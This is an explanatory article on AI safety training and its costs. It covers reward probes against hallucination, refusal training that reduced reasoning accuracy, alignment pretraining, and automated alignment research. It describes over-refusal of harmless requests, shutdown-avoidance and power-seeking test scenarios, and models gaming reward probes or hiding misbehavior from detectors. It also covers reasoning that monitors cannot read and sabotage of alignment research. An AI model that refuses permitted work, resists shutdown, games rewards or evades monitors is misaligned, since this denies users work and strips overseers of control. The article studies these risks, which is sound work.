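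A model could earn a good score from the probe with unreadable or irrelevant text, so the team had the original Gemma judge whether the response was readable and on topic, and multiplied the three scores. A correction with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 earns 0.72, while one that gets 0 for readability earns nothing. The team also steered the model towards a mix of 60 percent corrections and 40 percent retractions, since retracting a claim is easier than fixing it.

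The team estimates that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, and would have cost $344,000 if Gemini had checked every response.

### What the training achieved

On held-out questions, the complete system reduced hallucinations, meaning false claims, by 58 percent. For this result, Gemma wrote 32 versions of each response and the system used the probes to pick one.

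| Where the reduction came from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevented later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with individual false claims | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations depends least on the training. If an answer gets a date wrong and the system inserts a correction right away, the model is less likely to build the next paragraph on the mistake. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, acknowledges that the untrained Gemma already got a reduction of 24.9 points when the system inserted its responses. With the untrained model, the whole setup worked about as well as the trained system without insertions, which reduced hallucinations by 31 percent. Roughly 27 of the 58 points therefore depend on the training and on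 picking the best of 32 responses. Someone who uses the trained model without the probes gets only the 10 points in the first row.

The probes caught only 56 percent of the false claims, and Gemma properly corrected or retracted 58 percent of those, so the system dealt directly with about a third of all the false claims. Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final evaluation. If it tends to misjudge some kinds of claim, the evaluation would contain the same mistakes, although the team also checked many of its verdicts by hand.

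General ability hardly changed. The average score on ten standard benchmarks was 63.4 percent both before and after training. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. The score on grade-school mathematics rose slightly, from 72.3 to 73.0 percent. However, the team's testing setup gave the original Gemma much lower scores than Google had reported, such as 23.3 percent instead of 83.8 on the MATH benchmark. Because the setup captured so little of the model's ability, it could have missed a loss or a gain.

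The trained model did not simply become more cautious. Without inserted corrections, its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9 percent of the time.

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, a retraction makes the model more honest about its ignorance and a correction makes it more accurate. Both draw on information the model already had. The team had Gemma, before this training, write 256 responses to each false claim. Using the probes to choose among them gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than asking Gemma to grade them. The training seems to have elicited an existing ability, much as RLHF did for following instructions. Customers would value the result for similar reasons. A company that sells medical or legal software would pay for fewer false claims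 whether or not it cared about AI risk.

The method could have a larger effect on capabilities than this experiment had. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is limited mainly because programs can't check some qualities, and the method supplies a reward for those qualities that takes little compute. Prasad and colleagues want to use it next to make models less eager to agree with users, and to shorten models' code and reasoning without loss of performance. Shortening code and reasoning would cut the cost of running a model and has little to do with safety.

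Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a broader plan, "intentional design", in which developers would see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. The paper illustrates this with a text in which someone solves mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the pirate talk. Intentional design would break the model's update into parts, label them in plain language and keep only the mathematics.

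Developers could use this control over learning to stop a model from accidentally picking up bad habits, a serious alignment problem. They could also use it to help a model learn more from less data, and Goodfire lists efficient learning from written feedback as one of the two main benefits. So far, the company's techniques can shape only fairly simple behavior. If they improve, work on them will be hard to classify as safety or capability research, because the same control serves both.

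### Whether training spoils the check

Many safety researchers object to any use of interpretability in training because they want to keep it as an independent check on finished models. If training rewards a model whenever a detector finds nothing wrong, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving in a form the detector no longer recognizes, and both would earn the same reward. In the second case, the developer would lose a warning sign while believing the problem was solved. This would be worse than an ordinary spillover, since the work would also make existing safety tools less useful.

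Goodfire agrees that the concern is reasonable and that simple versions of such training fail in this way. Its main answer is that RLFR reads the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. Training can change what the new model writes but not how the frozen copy represents it, so the new model can't get more reward just by rearranging its own activations. The company also reports that the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. It thinks this is because changing the model's behavior was easier than changing how it represents facts.

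The frozen copy prevents one way of gaming the reward, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly, a risk with any learned reward model. Prasad and colleagues say their safeguard worked in this experiment but that more optimization might change the result. The experiment covered one model, one kind of behavior and about 360 training steps, so it can't show what would happen in a much longer run at a company training its strongest model.

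Goodfire's second answer is to use some interpretability tools for training and keep others for testing. Tools for training have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer could use slow, thorough ones for a single test before release. The company describes this and other solutions as hypothetical so far. It also concedes that tools that rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information might fail together.

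Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability being used to train models as well as test them. It sells a platform called Silico for shaping what models learn, and in February 2026 it announced a new round of investment. If developers decided to use interpretability only as a test, the company would lose much of the market for its main idea. Goodfire says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence and wants to speed up alignment methods because others seem to be racing towards one. That may be sincere, but companies with other aims can also use any method it publishes.

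Hallucinations are also an unusually favorable case for this kind of training because developers can look up facts such as dates. If a probe stopped detecting false claims, they could find out by comparing its outputs with the facts. They have no such reference for a model's hidden goals, so a probe for deception could stop working without anyone noticing.

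## Where safety training costs performance

Goodfire's training against false claims left its model's average test scores unchanged, but other safety training has lowered scores. InstructGPT lost points on reading and translation tests until OpenAI mixed ordinary text back into its training, and some reasoning models have lost far more. These losses are the clearest evidence against the claim that applying a safety method to a model makes it more useful.

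### Refusals that halved accuracy

Training a model to reason can undo some of its earlier safety training, so developers often add another round afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this extra round affects reasoning. They trained s1.1-32B, a public reasoning model, to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful questions, going through the set five times.

The team tried two sets of refusals. SafeChain, generated by a larger DeepSeek model, has a long chain of reasoning before each refusal. In DirectRefusal, which the team made itself, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" The team then asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions, used another model to judge the answers, and tested the model's reasoning on two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions.

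| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 60.4% | 40.0% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 87.4% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 32.5% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors and eliminated nearly all the model's harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on every test than it had before reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. Reasoning training had itself made the model less safe, more than tripling its rate of harmful answers.

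The team repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same base, a DeepSeek model and LIMO. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, but reduced its share of harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. It lowered LIMO's score by eight points and slightly increased its share of harmful answers.

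DirectRefusal's safety tax on s1.1-32B is 30.9 points by the measure in *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method for avoiding such losses. However, the figure applies to one rather crude recipe. All 1,000 examples were harmful questions, so the data included no examples of reasoning about ordinary ones. Training on the same one-sentence thought thousands of times may have taught the model to think less about everything. Huang and colleagues also caution that their results might not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1.

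The measure of harm was also broad. In one of the team's examples, a user asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original model worked it out, which counted as harmful, while the model trained on SafeChain wrongly concluded there wasn't one.

### Why unfamiliar answers do damage

Huang and colleagues guessed that SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's performance so little because a related model had written the data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, developed this into a fuller explanation. If a model learns from text that it would rarely write itself, training has to change many of its habits, including some that its mathematical ability may depend on.

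They measure the size of the change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log [r(y) / p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y, and r(y) is the probability of that answer in the training data. RLHF's drift penalty is based on the same quantity. If every answer in the training data has to pass a safety filter, the divergence splits into two parts:

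KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

Here α is the share of the original model's answers that pass the filter, and p⁺ is how often the model gives each answer among those that pass. The first part is the unavoidable change from making the model safe, and the second is the extra change from making it sound like whoever wrote the data.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a carefully reasoned refusal 15 percent of the time, refuses curtly 5 percent of the time, and helps the other 80 percent. Then α is 0.2 and the unavoidable part is 1.61. The extra part is 0.95 if the training data come from a model whose refusals are curt 90 percent of the time, and zero if they come from the original model's own refusals in their usual proportions.

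Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its skills, but one of their experiments supports the explanation. They had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, write refusals to the same prompts, then trained each on the other's refusals. Both got worse at reasoning. Qwen3 lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when trained on its own refusals.

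Copying a weaker reasoner might explain only part of Qwen3's decline, because Qwen3 ended up at about 42 percent, well below the 54 percent of the model it was copying. The DeepSeek model also got worse, even though it was copying a better reasoner.

### Training a model on its own refusals

A model that usually complies with harmful requests produces few refusals to learn from, and filtering alone doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues tried keeping a prompt only if the model answered it safely five times out of five. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time then has a 3 percent chance of being kept, compared with 77 percent for one it answers safely 95 percent of the time. The model therefore trains mostly on prompts it already answers safely, and in the experiment Qwen3-8B became no safer.

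ThinkSafe, a safety training method, adds an instruction to harmful prompts saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal, and a safety classifier discards any unsafe answers. The researchers remove the added instruction, mix in the model's normal answers to harmless prompts, and train the model on the result. The method relies on the model being able to recognize harm even in requests it usually goes along with.

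The team tested ThinkSafe on seven models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. All seven gave fewer harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose for four models and fell by at most one point for the other three. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 35.1 to 9.1 percent, while its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.4 percent.

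The rise in accuracy probably isn't a benefit of safety training. Nearly all of it came from GPQA, where Qwen3-8B gained nine points, but all five rival methods also raised its score there by seven to eleven points. The original model may have scored low for an unrelated reason, such as how it formatted its answers. Qwen3-8B's average on the other three tests barely moved, from 84.5 to 84.7 percent. A safer conclusion is that ThinkSafe didn't measurably reduce the model's accuracy.

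The safety gains also warrant some caution because the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, selected the training data and judged the harmful answers in the evaluation. The models may have learned to give answers that this particular classifier rates as safe. The tests used single prompts rather than long conversations, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues also tested DirectRefusal and found a much smaller loss than Huang and colleagues had. Across the seven models, the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, whereas Huang and colleagues had trained every parameter. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but much of the original 31-point loss may have come from training every parameter.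 LoRA also improved safety less, and Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to 24.4 percent of HarmBench requests.

Lee and colleagues also tested the question that Huang and colleagues had left open about reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-0.6B using GRPO with a reward for safe answers, and its accuracy rose from 45.0 to 45.7 percent. ThinkSafe lowered the model's accuracy by one point but made it safer than GRPO did, and took about three hours instead of 21. Adding a penalty for drift on harmless prompts raised ThinkSafe's accuracy to 45.5 percent and took another 24 minutes of computing. In Leike's terms, a developer can reduce the performance tax by accepting a development tax.

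### Teaching alignment before post-training

Another way to avoid overwriting skills is to start alignment training earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested their suspicion that base models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI, including stories in which an AI turns against its makers. They compared versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

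For one version, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. The documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The team then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain power or protect its own goals.

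The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, while the model trained with the added documents did so 9 percent of the time. On 1,503 questions about scenarios the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the rates less, to 31 percent on the first set of questions and 22 percent on the second.

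The effect also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model with the added documents chose it 9 percent of the time. But choosing between two written options is a weak test of how a system would act, and the models were too small for more realistic tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the second set was somewhat familiar.

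The added documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49 to 45 percent. Scores fell most, by 11 points each, on easy science questions and practical common sense. When the team added the documents only during the last tenth or the last hundredth of base training, the average was 47 percent. Starting later also makes the method easier to adopt, because a developer can apply it to an existing base model.

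Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax and say that factual knowledge held up well. It did in the version with documents throughout training, which lost two points on MMLU, but the two later versions lost six. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. A loss of two to four points could be partly noise, or a real decline that a better mix of data would reduce.

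### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its mathematical ability and still become less useful by refusing too much. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program should get an answer, but a model that has learned to avoid talk of killing may refuse. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure this *over-refusal*, so Lee and colleagues tested for it separately with harmless prompts from a test called XSTest.

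The original Qwen3-8B refused 0.4 percent of harmless requests. It refused 37.6 percent after safety training with DirectRefusal and 1.2 percent after training with ThinkSafe. The smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6 percent after DirectRefusal. STAR-1, which trains on a larger model's refusals, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B safer on harmful requests than ThinkSafe did, but the model then refused 12 percent of harmless requests and lost about three points of reasoning accuracy.

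Better training can reduce over-refusal, but developers still have to decide how cautious a model should be. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a software flaw, and ten of them plan to exploit it. A rule that blocks nine of the ten attackers and 5 percent of everyone else will turn away about 50 legitimate users. A stricter rule might block the last attacker but turn away many more legitimate users. A model that better distinguishes the two groups can block more attackers and turn away fewer legitimate users, but it can't remove the trade-off if an attacker and a defender send the same message.

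OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This claim rests on the company's own tests. If it holds, the change is what economists call a *Pareto improvement*, which makes one thing better and nothing else worse. But OpenAI deliberately trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high risk, so some people with legitimate purposes will probably find it less useful.

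### Keeping reasoning readable

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and overseers can read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehavior. Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that writing out the steps helps both capability and safety, since it improves the answers and gives monitors more information. They cited experiments in which a monitor that read an agent's reasoning detected cheating significantly better than one that saw only its actions.

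But Google DeepMind's researchers also warned that the two benefits might not always go together. If models reason better in internal numbers that people can't read, requiring readable text will reduce performance. The researchers didn't know how large this reduction would be and called for more work to measure it. They made a similar point about several other designs meant to make AI agents safer, most of which nobody had tested in leading systems.

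This became a practical issue in 2026, when OpenAI built part of Astra as a *looped transformer*. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same block of layers several times before producing any output, so some of the reasoning never becomes text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing.

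Leike measures lost performance as a tax, the percentage of extra computing needed to make up for it. By this measure, a developer who gave up a 50 percent saving would need twice the computing, a tax of 100 percent, and one who gave up a 90 percent saving would face a tax of 900 percent. These figures are probably too high for a model like Astra, because looping mainly saves memory. The repeated passes share the same parameters, but each pass still takes computing.

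OpenAI told critics that it had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If so, it gave up some efficiency for safety. Outsiders can't yet judge how much, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to publish more about the design later. Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

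Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, though not necessarily because of the loops. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is mainly because Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. It can also do much more without writing anything down. When it reasons at length, most of the difference in monitorability disappears. OpenAI was still looking for the causes, but was "quite confident" that the architecture did not explain one related change, Astra's greater control over what its reasoning contains.

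If more capable models need fewer written steps, ordinary progress will make their written reasoning less useful to overseers even if nobody tries to hide it. A developer could recover some of the lost information by making the model write more, but this would take more computing and slow its answers. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's use of outside tools, which it says takes significant computing. Capability benchmarks would not measure this extra computing.

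The company also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. But if the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could have come from Astra writing less reasoning.

### Whether the cost is inherent

The table compares the training methods. For the Qwen3 models, the safety failure rate averages three rates of harmful answers and the rate of refusing harmless requests. Both Qwen3 models took the same tests, but s1.1-32B and the 6.9-billion-parameter model each took a different set, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

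| Method | Model | Safety failures | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, changing all parameters | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 0.8% (harmful answers) | 63.4% → 32.5% |
| SafeChain, changing all parameters | s1.1-32B | 60.4% → 30.8% (harmful answers) | 63.4% → 56.3% |
| DirectRefusal, lighter training | Qwen3-8B | 19.6% → 23.0% | 76.1% → 78.0% |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-8B | 19.6% → 4.5% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
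| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% → 29.7% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety reward | Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% → 37.0% | 45.0% → 45.7% |
| Alignment pretraining, then post-training | 6.9 billion parameters | 34% → 9% (misaligned choices) | 49% → 45% |

Most of the loss that Huang and colleagues measured seems to come from an early version of the method. Later methods made models much safer with little or no loss of reasoning ability, although nobody has shown this for ThinkSafe on a model as large as s1.1-32B. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This shows that strong reasoning and safety can coexist, which is further evidence against an inherent conflict between them. It doesn't show that the safety training left performance intact, because the study compared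 finished models.

A slight loss of performance may remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the available remedies reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, though the survey appeared before ThinkSafe. Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. But when Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B became less safe and lost about 3.5 points of accuracy.

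In principle, a safety requirement can't raise the best performance developers could achieve, because it only rules out some possible models. It doesn't lower that performance if one of the best models also meets the requirement. This seems plausible for refusing harmful requests, since a model doesn't need to be willing to help with a poisoning to solve equations. It is less plausible for ambiguous requests, because a model that can't tell who is asking will still refuse some legitimate ones. The performance lost by requiring readable reasoning depends on how much better models can get by thinking without words, and Astra's growing ability to work without written steps suggests that this loss may increase.

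## AI systems that do alignment research

If models keep getting harder to oversee, safety methods will have to improve at least as fast as the models do. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to achieve this by having AI systems do much of the alignment research. The plan depends on capability progress, because a model has to be a competent researcher before it can help. It also links safety research closely to capabilities research, since a model that can do alignment research can do most other AI research too.

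### The plan and Leike's doubt about it

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said he expected AI to take over one kind of task after another from all the team's members, rather than replace them one by one. People would concentrate on the remaining tasks.

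Leike had made the case for this approach in 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He thought that solving the whole alignment problem might be beyond human researchers, but that they could build a system just capable enough and aligned enough to help align its successors. He argued that alignment research had more ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organization turn money into research by buying computing power. He also argued that recognizing a good idea is often easier than having one, so people could choose the best of a hundred or a million suggestions.

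Leike acknowledged that a system only slightly different from the automated alignment researcher he wanted might be one that "accelerates AI progress faster than alignment progress". Researchers doing experimental alignment work spend their time in much the same way as other machine-learning researchers, so an AI that is good at one kind of research will probably be good at the other. Leike answered that other machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway, as soon as models were capable enough, so working on an automated alignment researcher would not change the overall pace. Even if he is right, alignment research may not keep up once AI systems do both kinds of research.

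OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Both companies still pursue the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help the people building new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

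### Ten failures with known tests

Several of Anthropic's experiments in 2026 tested parts of the plan. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around safety training). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between weak and correct supervision, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

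The broadest test came in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train ten kinds of misbehavior out of small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
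| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
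| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, then chooses a training method.
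2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Other copies of Claude check that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent shares the result.

The agents could choose any training method and create their own data, but they could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from Claude or any larger model. Without the rule against copying, an agent could have trained the small model to imitate Claude, which would show only that Claude was already better behaved.

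Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. The team measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.47 but the geometric mean is 0.34. If the model doesn't improve on one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

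According to a summary by Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they made the models safer in nearly all the simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

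Most of the agents' methods were not new. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. This fits Leike's view that the research is short of labor, because the agents made progress by trying many versions of known ideas. The result gives little reason to expect agents to find new ideas where the known ones fail.

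### The comparison with people

The team also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written about at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

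Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their results and try again while the researchers could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general capability. Some ideas improved safety but scored zero because they failed that check, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed.

The agents' scores also benefited from luck, since each was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would appear about eight points better than it was. The most striking contrast is with the average human idea. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better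 than the best human idea.

Another experiment also suggests that these agents need little guidance. The team started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do without human ideas. People had also chosen the failures and built the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

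### Effects on general capability

To limit the alignment tax, the team tested every trained model on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's score on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. This rule can be lenient, since on a test with 400 questions and an original score of 60 percent, a model could lose more than nine points and still pass. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody tested.

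The experiment is therefore evidence that automated safety research can avoid large losses, and it shows no sign that the methods made the models more capable. The research system itself could still contribute to capability research, because Anthropic has published its code and a developer could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics. But the code has probably saved capability researchers little time, since they already have similar tools. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including agents that train small models to do better on question-answering tests and agents that beat human experts at optimizing a model of GPT-2's level.

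The part of the study closest to the original plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for open models use hundreds of times more.

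This result is impressive if it holds up, because a cheaper way to align a finished model would cut both the development tax and the time to release. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to 158 on an index of general capability. It also selected its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final scores. The team didn't check whether the improvement would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

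### How much AI research AI already does

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI now does a large part of all kinds of research there. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which is based on the company's internal messages and documents and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

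OpenAI's figures are self-reported too. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did. OpenAI cautions that research overall is probably not speeding up in proportion to these figures, because other steps become the bottleneck.

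Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

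Anthropic later gave METR much greater access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing evidence about automated research could cause a capability spillover, so the public has to judge the pace of AI research without some of the best evidence.

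Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents as researchers without relying on a company's records. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The human authors graded the agents' papers. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

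The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken equipment and running hundreds of experiments, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. But they lacked research judgment. They started with promising ideas, abandoned them after small, inadequate tests, and spent less than half of their budgets. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

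Both questions were close to safety research. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was how well developers can control the personas a model adopts. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for, which Hendrycks and Mazeika would count as monitoring. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them, so it can't show how often agents fail. But it fits the results of Chen and colleagues. The same model, Opus 4.8, did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

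None of these measures settles whether AI is speeding up capability research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not be enough to answer that question and proposes better measures.

### Easier checking favors capability

AI agents do best on tasks with a clear score, and capability research has more of these tasks than safety research does. A developer can easily measure whether a model trains faster or solves more programming problems. Safety researchers can test for sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, but they have no test for whether a system would betray its developers in a situation nobody has thought to simulate.

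*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, explains why automating alignment research could be dangerous as well as slow. It might fail because a hostile system sabotages it, or because nobody finds a solution. It might also produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe, whereas they would know if they had found no solution.

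Anthropic's blog presents the ten-failures paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper claims success only for "well-characterized" failures, a limit its title reflects. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project becomes

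1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Suppose AI does its part ten times as fast in both fields, but can do 80 percent of capability research and only 50 percent of safety research. Capability research then becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times. Making the AI even faster barely helps safety research, which could never more than double its speed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has met this problem in its own engineering, where people reviewing code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

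The real shares could be closer together, because choosing a new architecture or deciding which experiment to scale up also takes judgment. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much leading AI development depends on open-ended research. If it depends heavily on such research, the weaknesses they found will hold back capability research as well.

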